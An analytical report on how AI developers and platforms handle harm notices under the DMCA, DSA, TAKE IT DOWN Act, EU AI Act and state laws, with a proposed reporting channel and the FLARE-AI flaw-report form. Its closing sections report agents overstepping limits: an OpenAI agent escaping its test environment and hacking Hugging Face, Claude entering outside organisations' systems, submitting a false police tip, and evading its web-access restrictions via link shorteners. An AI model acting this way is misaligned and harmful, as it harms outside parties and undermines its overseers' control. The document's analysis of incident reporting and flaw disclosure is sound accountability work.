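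CCDH's test avoids much of this problem because the researchers chose the 20 reports before they knew how OpenAI would respond. The test still covered only one company, one account and two conversations, and OpenAI may have treated the reports as duplicates. The researchers had sometimes told ChatGPT that the material was for a presentation, which might have made a reviewer less worried. They checked the inbox for replies but did not retest the chatbot, so they don't know whether OpenAI fixed it. OpenAI promises on its help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* that it reviews such reports and may remove content.

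### What the published totals count

OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) contains the most flattering figures. In 2024 the company received 76,626 requests worldwide to correct personal data, completed 98.6% of them at least in part, and responded in under 72 hours on average. Yet OpenAI told noyb in a 2024 case that it could not correct a date of birth in ChatGPT's answers. Most of the requests probably concerned details in users' own accounts, since the example OpenAI gives of why it might refuse a request is that it could not verify the account. The figures are therefore very weak evidence of how OpenAI responds to people in Hood's position.

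OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 794 government requests for user data in the first half of 2026, including 28 emergency requests. An earlier OpenAI report lists 309 for the previous six months, including ten emergency requests, one of which led to disclosure. The company sent 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child abuse material in the first half of 2026. These totals do not include warnings from people like Doe.

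The DSA requires something closer to a count of harm notices. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company sorts notices by the violation the sender alleged and reports median handling times. The figure for a broad category is the median of its subcategories' medians, regardless of how many notices each contains. If one subcategory had 1,000 notices with a median of 100 hours, and two others had two notices each with a median of one hour, the category's figure would be one hour. The report covers only the EU, and its list of services includes the first version of Sora but not Sora 2, which the studios complained about.

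Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers eight months of 2025 and only some features of Claude.ai, while OpenAI's report covers twelve months. Differences between the two companies' totals would mostly reflect differences in their definitions. Anthropic (2025) also reported 690,000 banned accounts and 35,000 appeals for the first half of 2025, but did not separate bans that followed an outsider's complaint from those that its own software prompted.

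Industry totals have similar gaps. ChannelLife's *HackerOne warns of widening AI security & testing gap* (2026) reports that valid AI-related submissions to the bounty platform more than tripled after 2024, but "valid" excludes those that triage staff reject. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up from 233, but these are harmful events counted whether or not anyone told the developer.

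### Which companies can be compared

The Future of Life Institute gives xAI an F for current harms, Meta a D-, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Anthropic a B-. Response to incidents is only one of nine indicators behind each grade, and each reviewer decides how much it counts. Other indicators cover subjects such as watermarking and military use. The institute relies mainly on public information and cannot verify what companies tell it. Five of the nine companies answered its survey, and xAI and DeepSeek were among the four that did not.

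A few of the differences are reliable enough to draw conclusions from. Disney sent similar demands to four companies, and only Midjourney neither changed anything nor promised to, although it received its letter before the studios had sued anyone over generative AI. DeepSeek gave one regulator a useless answer and did not answer one security company at all, so it is fair to call it uncommunicative, but it also made the fastest repair in the table.

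The evidence is not enough to rank OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. OpenAI has ten rows, from almost every kind of sender, while Anthropic has four, three from security researchers and one from a regulator. Nobody in these cases complained to Anthropic that Claude had defamed them or helped a stalker. That may be because Claude causes these harms less often, because fewer people use it, or because Anthropic settled such complaints before they became news.

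## Whether DMCA and DSA procedures fit AI systems

Most of the senders compared above could not rely on a statutory notice procedure. The DMCA and the DSA would give them one if those laws covered what a model generates. But legislators wrote both laws assuming that a complaint concerns a stored item with an address, that a user supplied it, that removing it ends the harm, and that the service is only an intermediary.

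### Items with and without an address

Character.AI's characters and Grok's replies on X have web addresses, so a moderator can find and delete them. ChatGPT's false story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen existed only in a conversation, so it had no web address.

The web address of one image is also less useful when the system can make another in seconds. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) explain in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* that making and sharing a sexual fake used to require finding a tool, getting a photograph of the target, generating the image in private, and publishing it somewhere else. On X, one public request to Grok does all of this.

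Researchers collected about two million public Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March 2026, and examined the roughly 50,000 in which Grok had generated an image. About 3% of these contained a sexualised image of a real person that they classed as non-consensual. X had announced more than a month earlier that Grok's account would stop putting real people in revealing clothing. Private individuals made up almost a quarter of the targets. Users often reached the final image through a series of small edits to clothing, pose or body shape, and deleting that image does not stop anyone from repeating the edits.

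### Who supplied the material

A user supplies a prompt and perhaps a photograph, and the model generates the image, but developers tend to treat the user as the author. X compared prompting Grok with uploading illegal content, and in July 2026 xAI sued a user over child sexual abuse material made with Grok. According to Masnick, Beadon and Pfefferkorn, who write for the technology site Techdirt, xAI was itself being sued by people who hold it responsible for such images.

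A user can be guilty of ordering an illegal picture and a company liable for producing it, so both claims could succeed. But treating the user as the author doesn't work in Holmen's case, because he only asked ChatGPT who he was.

### Section 512 and section 230

Section 512(c) of the US copyright statute protects a host from liability for infringement "by reason of the storage at the direction of a user". A developer can argue that the user directs the whole process by writing the prompt and saving the result. Courts have read the phrase broadly. In *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012), a federal appeals court held that YouTube could keep its protection even though its software converted users' videos to other formats and suggested related ones.

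YouTube's software, however, processed videos that users had supplied, whereas Midjourney generates the picture of Yoda itself. A court could therefore shield Midjourney from liability for storing the picture in its gallery but not for generating it. That seems the better reading, though American courts do not appear to have settled the point. A host also loses the safe harbour if it profits directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control. A developer that chooses the training data and the filters has far more control over a picture than YouTube has over an upload. A chatbot's developer has a better claim to protection when the chatbot only links to an infringing page, because section 512(d) covers tools that direct users to other sites.

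Section 230, which does not apply to copyright, prevents courts from treating a service as the publisher of information "provided by another information content provider". An information content provider is anyone responsible, even "in part", for creating or developing the information. The argument for protecting chatbots is that other people wrote both the training text and the prompt, and the software only recombines them. Courts have protected search engines that automatically display extracts from web pages.

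But an extract repeats words on the page, while nobody had written that Mark Walters embezzled money until ChatGPT did. OpenAI was very likely at least partly responsible for that sentence. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote section 230, have said that it does not cover generative AI, though their view does not bind judges. A developer would have a stronger defence if its chatbot accurately summarised a web page that turned out to be defamatory.

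A developer can also win without section 230, as OpenAI did against Walters.

### ChatGPT's status under the DSA

The DSA defines hosting as storing information "provided by, and at the request of," a user. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) discusses an argument by Hacker and colleagues that a chatbot doesn't meet this definition because the model produces the text. Hacker and colleagues cite a ruling of the EU's Court of Justice that a service can lose its status as a host if it stops being neutral, for example by promoting its users' content. A service that writes the content intervenes even more than one that promotes it.

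Lorente and Gardhouse accept that ChatGPT's answers are not hosted content, but argue that OpenAI does host custom GPTs and users' prompts. A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT to which a user has added instructions and files, and which the user can publish. The argument is convincing for custom GPTs, because they are much like uploaded files. For prompts, Lorente and Gardhouse argue that users implicitly ask OpenAI to store them, since users expect to return to old conversations. By that reasoning, an airline that keeps its customers' chat messages might be a host too. Treating prompts as hosted content also would not have helped Holmen, because the question was lawful and only ChatGPT's answer was false.

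On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the DSA. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it responds to prompts and queries, including by searching the web.

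OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, these include assessing and reducing the risks that the service poses to minors, mental well-being and fundamental rights, and the risk that it spreads illegal content. OpenAI must also undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. It is uncertain whether all of these duties apply to conversations in which ChatGPT does not search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may count as a "related system", which OpenAI would have to include in its risk assessment.

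The designation leaves open whether OpenAI is legally required to process the notices people send it. Articles 16 and 17 require hosts to process notices and give reasons, but the DSA does not specify whether a search engine is a host. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that it is, but scholars disagree. For now, OpenAI acts as if the duty applied. Its DSA report for 2025 covers ChatGPT and the catalogue of custom GPTs, and OpenAI counts the Article 16 notices it receives. CCDH's researchers, who got one reply to 20 reports, might have had a clear legal complaint if it were settled that these duties apply to OpenAI.

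According to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026), the Commission had designated 28 services by then. ChatGPT appears to be the only standalone chatbot among them. The Commission's case against X, a designated platform, covers Grok's replies on X. Smaller chatbots are far below the threshold for designation. For example, DuckDuckGo's *Digital Services Act (EU 2022/2065)* reports that its chatbot, Duck.ai, has about 0.6 million EU users a month.

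### LAION-5B: deleting the data and keeping the model

The German non-profit LAION published LAION-5B, a list of links to billions of online images, with captions. Developers used it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory began investigating it in September 2023, after another researcher noticed suspicious keywords in a public dataset, according to Fortune (2023). Thiel found 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them.

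The images were on ordinary websites. According to Fortune (2023), the investigators worked with the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and other charities to report the links to law enforcement. Notice and action suited this part of the problem because each image had an address and its host could delete it.

LAION's list did not contain the images, and LAION had collected the links itself rather than receiving them from users. It still acted quickly. On 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published its findings, LAION withdrew the dataset and a smaller one, LAION-400M, out of "an abundance of caution", according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed*. LAION released a cleaned version in August 2024. The Decoder's *LAION releases AI dataset Re-LAION-5B purged of links to child abuse images* reports that LAION had removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 from the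 Stanford report, after checking the dataset against lists from its partners.

Neither step changed the models that developers had already trained. Stable Diffusion 1.5, trained on part of LAION-5B, stayed on the model-sharing site Hugging Face until late August 2024, when Runway, one of the companies that developed the model, took it down. People who had already downloaded it kept their copies.

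Nobody knows how much those images affected what the models can do. Researchers had previously thought that image generators produced abuse imagery by combining what they learned from adult pornography and from innocent photographs of children. A model trained on the cleaned dataset might still be able to do that. Removing the links was right for the children in the photographs, but a complaint about what a model generates needs a different remedy.

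In a similar case in October 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reported that NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images for training software to detect nudity, included over 120 images of known victims of child abuse. The site that distributed the collection removed the images after the centre sent a notice, but this did not change the classifiers and models that the NudeNet project had already produced. Of 50 academic projects the centre reviewed, 13 had used the collection and 29 had used one of those classifiers or models.

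### A test of X's reporting forms

Notice and action should work best for a picture that a user has posted on a social network. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, tested this on X before the TAKE IT DOWN Act. They used AI to make nude pictures of five fictional women and checked with face recognition and image searches that the pictures resembled no real person. They posted all five pictures from each of ten new accounts, for a total of 50 posts. Posing as the women, they reported the posts of five accounts as copyright infringement and those of the other five as non-consensual nudity. Both kinds of report asked X to remove the picture immediately because the sender did not consent to it being posted.

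X removed all 25 pictures reported under copyright within 25 hours, taking 20.3 hours on average, but removed none of the 25 reported as non-consensual nudity within three weeks. It temporarily suspended the five accounts reported for copyright infringement and took no action against those reported for non-consensual nudity. X had promised in its policy to immediately and permanently suspend anyone who posted such images.

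X removed all the copies of each woman's picture within minutes of one another, so it may have made about five decisions rather than 25. The posts averaged eight views each, and X might have acted faster on a picture that was spreading. The nudity form required official identification, which the copyright form did not. A problem with the identification may have delayed the reports, though X did not tell the senders of any problem.

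Even with these reservations, a gap of 25 to zero is strong evidence that X treated the two kinds of report differently. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the law behind the copyright form. That is the most likely explanation, although X may simply have had a better-staffed copyright team.

Even the copyright form would have had drawbacks for a real victim. X passes the sender's name and street address to whoever posted the picture, which could be dangerous if that person is a stalker. In a preliminary test, reporting one copy of a picture did not lead X to remove the others. X also acted faster than is typical of the web. *A Law of One's Own* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that web hosts removed only 4% of the reported URLs of intimate images within 48 hours. The most frequently reported sites were small.

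### What the TAKE IT DOWN Act has changed

Since 19 May 2026, US federal law has required tech platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images that are reported to them. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* describes a review of 16 apps and platforms that week. All but Apple's App Store had a form for reporting intimate fakes, and X had added an option that named the law. Some forms were hard to find, and Bluesky's required an account.

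Indicator checked whether the forms existed, not whether anyone acted on them. Nobody appears to have repeated the test on X since the act took effect, so it is not known whether X now removes such pictures in time. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (Hindi, 2026) reports that Qiwei Li, the lead researcher, thinks the act may fix the failure her group found. But Li points out that victims must still search for the pictures, report them and start again when they reappear on another site. In the *TIDA Stakeholder Letter*, the FTC's chairman encourages platforms to reduce that work by sharing the digital fingerprints of removed images with StopNCII.org, so that other platforms can block them.

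The act has had no visible effect on sites devoted to sexual fakes. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) examines three of these sites after the House of Representatives passed the bill and the well-known site MrDeepFakes closed soon afterwards. The researchers used trends on comparable sites to estimate what would have happened without these events, and found no fall in output or in the number of contributors. The study predates the 48-hour rule, so it does not test the notice procedure.

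The act does drop the assumption that a user supplied the image, since the FTC has applied it to "nudify" sites. It is much less clear whether the act covers a general chatbot that occasionally makes such an image for one user. Even if it does, the developer could remove that image and let the chatbot keep making new ones.

### Mistaken and malicious notices

The test on X also shows how easily someone can get lawful material removed. The researchers told X that they owned the copyright in the pictures, and X accepted all 25 claims. The claims were probably invalid, because US law does not generally recognise copyright in an image that a machine made without a human author.

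*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), by Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, studied errors in DMCA notices using a random sample from 108 million removal requests, most of them sent to Google's search engine. About 4% of the requests targeted material that plainly did not match the work named in the notice, and 28% raised clear questions about their validity. Most of the senders used automated systems. The services interviewed for the study rarely received counter-notices, so the right to object did little to correct the errors.

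Some false notices are deliberate. In 2023 Google sued two people, accusing them of using at least 65 accounts to send fraudulent notices against more than 117,000 web addresses, many of them competitors' shops. AI has made such notices easier to write. The *Transparency Report Update* (2026) from Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, reports that people continued to exploit the DMCA procedure in the second half of 2025 and warns that they are increasingly using AI to abuse both the DMCA and the DSA.

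The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which has no counter-notice procedure, may have the same problem. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford is especially concerned about false reports against transgender people, sex workers who consented to their pictures, and political speech, according to Indicator.

If a wrongful notice led an AI developer to add a name filter like ChatGPT's, it could do more damage than the loss of one web page.

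### How notices fare under the DSA

Platforms usually remove content reported by expert organisations. Point de Contact, the French trusted flagger that received AI Forensics' Grok findings, sent platforms 29,640 notices in 2025. Platforms removed 28,800 of the reported items (97%), including 99.88% of those concerning child protection, according to Better Internet for Kids' *Point de Contact transparency report 2025*. These figures do not show how platforms treat notices from others, because trusted flaggers have priority by law and their staff can discard doubtful cases before sending a notice.

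Ordinary notices are harder to assess. KPMG lists Article 16 as a recurring difficulty in the audits of large platforms, and the duty to act against people who misuse the system was among those that drew the most negative audit opinions. According to OpenAI's report, its reviewers close a notice without action if they find no breach of the law or its terms, as the DSA intends. But without independent checks of individual decisions, outsiders cannot tell how often the reviewers are right. No user's notice in 2025 was backed by a national authority's order to act against illegal content, because OpenAI received no such orders that year.

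### Which parts would work for AI

A standard notice form is easy to adapt to AI systems. Instead of a web address, the sender can give the prompt, the answer, the date and the product, along with contact details and a statement of good faith. A form that lists what the company needs also saves the sender time. X, for example, initially rejected a short copyright message and asked for more information.

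Deadlines can work for AI systems too, but they have to suit the remedy. Li and colleagues note that online content gets most of its attention within about 30 hours, so even a 48-hour deadline is late for a nude image. A developer can block a picture or suspend an account in that time, but it cannot retrain a model. If the law set one short deadline for every remedy, developers would have good reason to stop at a narrow fix.

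The duty to give reasons is more useful for AI than for websites. Someone who reports a web page can open it again to see whether it is still there. Holmen could ask ChatGPT about himself repeatedly and still not know what answer his neighbour would get, so he needs OpenAI to explain what it changed.

Appeals are also necessary, but they have to be open to different people. When a host deletes a video, it can notify the person who uploaded it. When OpenAI blocked the name David Mayer, there was no uploader to notify. The block affected everyone with that name and everyone who wanted to write about them, so OpenAI would have had to publish enough about its filters for those people to discover the block and object.

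Removal does not work as the standard remedy for AI systems, because deleting an answer or a dataset does not stop the model from producing the same thing again. The DSA's duty to reduce systemic risks comes closer to requiring a general fix, but an individual cannot invoke it by sending a notice. Minnesota targeted the tool itself by banning "nudification" technology, and xAI sued to block the law in July 2026. Masnick strongly criticises Grok's undressing of people but considers the ban far too broad and probably unconstitutional.

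Immunity is the part of the DMCA and DSA procedures that fits AI systems worst. Congress and the EU protected hosts because the hosts had not made the illegal material and could not be expected to know about all of it. An AI developer's own system produced the false story or nude image, so deleting it afterwards is a poor reason to excuse the company from paying for the harm. The best argument for immunity is that without it, a company's lawyers may prefer not to receive notices, since a letter like Starbuck's to Google can later be used as evidence of what the company knew. The TAKE IT DOWN Act suggests a better incentive, because it protects good-faith removal without excusing a platform for having published the image.

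## What an effective reporting channel would require

A developer can handle notices well without a statute requiring it. Most parts of a good channel already exist somewhere. X's copyright team removed 25 pictures in about a day, some security teams confirm reports within hours, and the DSA requires hosts to explain their decisions. In the cases above, no developer visibly combined these parts in one channel open to everyone.

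### From the first click to the published figures

The channel needs one entry point that people outside the company can find. Wiz had to guess LinkedIn addresses to warn DeepSeek, and Facebook's support staff told Starbuck to contact whoever had posted an answer, although Meta's AI had written it. A link to a reporting form beside each answer would reach most users. But Jane Doe was complaining about someone else's account, so the form also has to work for people who don't have an account. The developer's staff should decide whether a report belongs with the security, privacy or safety team, because senders often can't tell.

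Before investigating reports, staff must rank them by how serious the harm could be and how soon it could happen. Doe's email about a stalker could arrive in the same inbox as a complaint about a wrong date of birth. A reviewer who doubts an alarming report should check it quickly rather than move it down the queue.

Each level of urgency needs its own deadlines. Google left Rehberger's report about invisible text without a known fix for almost 18 months, and no rule made that late. A workable set might be:

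| Urgency | Example | Staff read it within | First measure within | Reasoned decision within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger to someone's safety | a stalker is using the chatbot against the sender | 1 hour | 4 hours | 2 days |
| Harm that is spreading | a fake nude image of a real person | 4 hours | 24 hours | 3 days |
| Other harm to a particular person | the chatbot calls someone a criminal | 2 days | 7 days | 30 days |
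| A flaw with no known victim | hidden text can take over an agent | 2 days | 30 days | 45 days |

The time limit for images is half that in the TAKE IT DOWN Act because they spread quickly. The periods in the last row are similar to those Anthropic will give other organisations from January 2027. A flaw that is already exposing people's data would move up to the second row. At every level, the case stays open after the first measure, so a developer can't meet its obligations with a narrow fix alone.

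Someone on duty must have the authority to suspend an account, add a filter or switch off a feature without asking anyone else. Microsoft's security office had the report on EchoLeak but needed time to find the right engineers, and the Google employee who tried to help Starbuck evidently had no power over the product. The company should name this person to its regulator. The sender needs only a case number and a way to reply, since an employee's name could reach the stalker.

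In a reasoned decision, the company tells the sender what it found, what it changed and in which products, and what it refused to do. Meta's lawyer told Starbuck only that the company had made "enhancements", so Starbuck had no specific claim to test.

Senders also need a way to appeal to someone outside the company. Anthropic reversed its refusal of Rehberger's report after he published his findings, but a woman complaining about a nude image can hardly publish it to get her complaint reconsidered. The DSA's out-of-court bodies are the closest existing example. A body for AI would also need staff who can test a model and access to the developer's logs.

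After a fix, someone who did not build it should test the system again, with reworded prompts and in every product that uses the model. Meta's block on Starbuck's name worked for typed questions but not spoken ones. A model that gives 30 good answers in a row could still be failing almost one time in ten, and it takes about 300 in a row to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. New versions of the model need the same test, because retraining can bring old behaviour back.

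The last requirement is published statistics, because the public now hears mostly about notices that ended in lawsuits. For each level of urgency, the company should publish the number of notices it received, the share it handled on time, the share of fixes that failed a retest, and the share of decisions overturned on appeal.

### An urgent report, hour by hour

Suppose Tern, the invented company whose chatbot gave out a retired teacher's phone number, has built this channel and now sells an agent that can send email. At 9:10 on a Friday evening, a woman reports that her former husband is using the agent to harass her.

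| Time since the report | What happens | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | She finds the form through a web search. She gives his email address, pastes in two messages, one of which mentions her new home address, and ticks a box for danger. | Software puts the report at the top level, gives her a case number and advises her to call the police if he is nearby. |
| 25 minutes | A reviewer finds his account and searches it only for her name and addresses. | The report is credible: the agent has sent her 212 messages in nine days. |
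| 1 hour 30 minutes | The reviewer sees that only his two usual devices have used the account. The duty manager asks the woman whether it is safe to act now. | She says yes, and the manager suspends the account and preserves its records. |
| 26 hours | Tern writes to her with its decision. | The ban is permanent. Tern refuses to block her name, which many people share, or to give her his conversations without a court order. |
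| 3 days | He appeals, saying that she knew his password. | The account stays closed while an outside body considers the appeal. |
| 6 days | Engineers find that the agent goes on writing to people who have asked it to stop. | Tern changes the agent so that one refusal stops messages from every account. |
| 9 days | An outside tester tries 300 ways around the change. | Eleven work, all through Tern's phone app, so the engineers reopen the fix. |
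| 15 days | The tester repeats the 300 attempts. | None works, and Tern publishes a short account of the change. |
| 24 days | The outside body examines the login records. | It rejects his appeal. |

On the common measure, Tern acknowledges the report immediately, takes its first action after an hour and a half, and reaches a confirmed remedy after 15 days. Its response reaches the fifth level. Doe waited 146 days for the equivalent of the third row.

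The hardest part is explaining the suspension to the former husband. He deserves reasons, but he could work out who complained from almost any reason Tern gave. Tern could tell him at once that it has suspended the account for harassment, and hold back the details until his former wife has had time to get somewhere safe. If she had invented the story, he would be without an email agent until the outside body decided his appeal.

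### FLARE-AI: one report for many recipients

Reports made through Tern's form go only to Tern, but models from several companies often share a weakness. FLARE-AI, short for Flaw Reporting for AI, is an open-source form that can send one report to all of those companies. Longpre and colleagues designed it after comparing 12 existing reporting systems, including one from Anthropic, one from Google and two from OpenAI. The others included CERT, which coordinates security reports between software makers, and several databases of AI incidents.

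Only three of the 12 systems let senders stay anonymous. Nine allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations. OpenAI's form for reporting content, probably the one an ordinary user would find, offered none of these. Even where systems coordinated with other organisations, there was little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

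The forms also ranged from seven fields for OpenAI's bug bounty to 53 for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Short forms tend to omit details that engineers need. In most reporting systems, senders entered only the model's name or had to describe the rest themselves, even though Claude, for example, comes in several versions and runs inside other companies' products. Few included guidance on child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal to possess even as evidence.

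Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Nine worked for AI developers and 14 were academics. Senders wanted a short form, while recipients wanted enough detail to act on. Security researchers tested early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had already found, and pointed out problems such as unclear terms and questions with no "unknown" option. Apart from Thorn, a child-safety group, hardly any of the organisations represent people harmed by AI systems.

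The sender first answers whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could exploit it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form stops the submission and directs the sender to the proper authorities. The other two answers determine which further questions appear. Only six fields are compulsory, but a sender can fill in up to 30.

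FLARE-AI then turns the answers into a file that other organisations' software can read. If the sender has named a model, the system suggests sending the report to the model's developer and to relevant security bodies and incident databases. The sender chooses among them, and FLARE-AI delivers the report by email or directly into the recipient's system. By default it keeps no copy, and senders can also download the file and deliver it themselves. A sender like OX Security, which sent more than 30 separate reports about the Model Context Protocol, would save the most work.

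A recipient can still ignore the report. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs, and they did not design it to file the incident reports that regulators require. They warn that collecting reports of unrepaired flaws can attract attackers, and that small developers will find it harder than large ones to connect their systems.

The volume of reports could be a worse problem. Security teams already get more reports than they can check, and a form that sends each report to ten organisations will leave all ten checking the same bad ones. Recipients would have to share the checking, so that when one team finds a report is false, the other nine can skip it.

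### Protection for people who test AI systems

FLARE-AI grew out of a broader proposal, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and many of the same researchers. They recommended standard flaw reports, rules of conduct for the people who look for flaws, and a shared system for distributing reports. They also wanted developers to run disclosure programmes that accept much more than security flaws and offer a safe harbour to researchers who follow the rules.

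Researchers want this protection because testing a model's safeguards often means breaking its terms of service. The developer can close the researcher's account, which ends the research. In the United States, researchers may also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which punishes unauthorised access to computers, and about the part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that prohibits bypassing technical locks.

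A safe harbour can depend on conduct, which would make it harder for someone caught misusing a chatbot to gain protection by claiming to be a researcher. A malicious user will rarely have a record of taking no personal data, stopping once the flaw was clear and reporting it promptly. A test of conduct would also protect independent researchers such as Rehberger, whom a list of approved universities would leave out.

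A developer's promise not to sue binds only that developer. OX ran commands on six live commercial platforms that other companies operated, and Anthropic could not have promised that those companies would not sue. Only legislation, not a company, can exempt a researcher from the criminal law on child abuse images, so researchers who could test whether an image generator produces such images have the least protection.

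### What the law requires

The EU's *AI Act* (2024) defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Article 73 requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to report serious incidents to a national authority. They normally have up to 15 days, but only 10 for a death and two for disruption of critical infrastructure. This duty will have little practical effect for some time, because the EU has postponed the main rules on high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

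Article 55, which matters more for chatbots, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". This requirement has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets deadlines of two to 15 days depending on the harm.

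The Commission's AI Office soon began to use its powers, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered safety, cybersecurity and copyright. They went to more than 30 providers, which risk fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million if they mislead the Commission, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026).

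The EU AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had got into the systems of three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) repeats a Euronews report that the AI Office sent the questions because the documents the companies had volunteered were, in its view, insufficient. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson's warning that the Commission can "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases.

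Lawyers disagree about whether the act covers these incidents. It exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing "in real world conditions". The companies can say that they meant to test in a closed environment, and the Commission can answer that the agents ended up in the real world, where Hugging Face had not agreed to take part. The Commission's answer fits the purpose of the exemption better, since a research accident that affects outsiders is no longer only research. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that civil society groups were urging EU leaders in November to support full enforcement.

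California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. These incidents are limited to injuries caused by stolen model weights or by loss of control of a model, harm from a "catastrophic risk", and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The cases of the undressed women and the defamed mayor, and even the Tumbler Ridge shooting, would probably fall outside the definition.

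New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, covers similar developers but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it has occurred. Reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

Members of the public can report critical incidents to California's emergency office, and anyone in the EU can complain to a national authority about a breach of the AI Act, but none of these laws gives a harmed person a right to an answer from the developer. SB 53 does require large developers to send monthly updates on the investigation to an employee who anonymously reports a catastrophic danger through the company's internal process.

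Older European laws do more for outsiders. The DSA requires a reply where it applies. Under the GDPR, a company must answer a person's request about their own data within one month, or up to three for complex requests, and must explain any refusal. Holmen could use that right against a false story about himself, but it would not help a researcher who found that the chatbot falsely accuses hundreds of people of crimes.

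### When the developer must notify others

An AI agent can also harm people who don't know they have a reason to complain. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it invent and perform tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page concerned an unsolved murder and included a Philadelphia police form for tips. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" nearby, although the page described no suspect, and submitted the form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited submitting forms.

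The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*). They then found it in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators (Fortune, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that police officials met Anthropic's representatives. The department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

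Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September. Anthropic therefore took 72 days to notice the tip and nine more to tell the police, a total delay of 81 days. A law requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have shortened that delay by only six days. Faster review of what agents do on live websites would have helped far more.

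Anthropic published the case on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The paper also describes Claude exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, working around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get past limits on its own web access. Anthropic notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. It judged the effects minimal, which is fair for the tip, because a spam filter kept it from detectives and nobody read it. But Anthropic can't rely on other organisations to have a working spam filter.

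Anthropic did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This protects them but prevents outsiders from checking how soon each one was told. Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, names one of them, the State Department, and reports that agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to it in May and August.

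More serious incidents had also gone unnoticed for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude got into other organisations' systems during security tests. The company found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a case from January. Staff found the missing transcripts in August, while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Preparing for an outside review exposed the gap before the reviewers had read anything, which is a good argument for such reviews.

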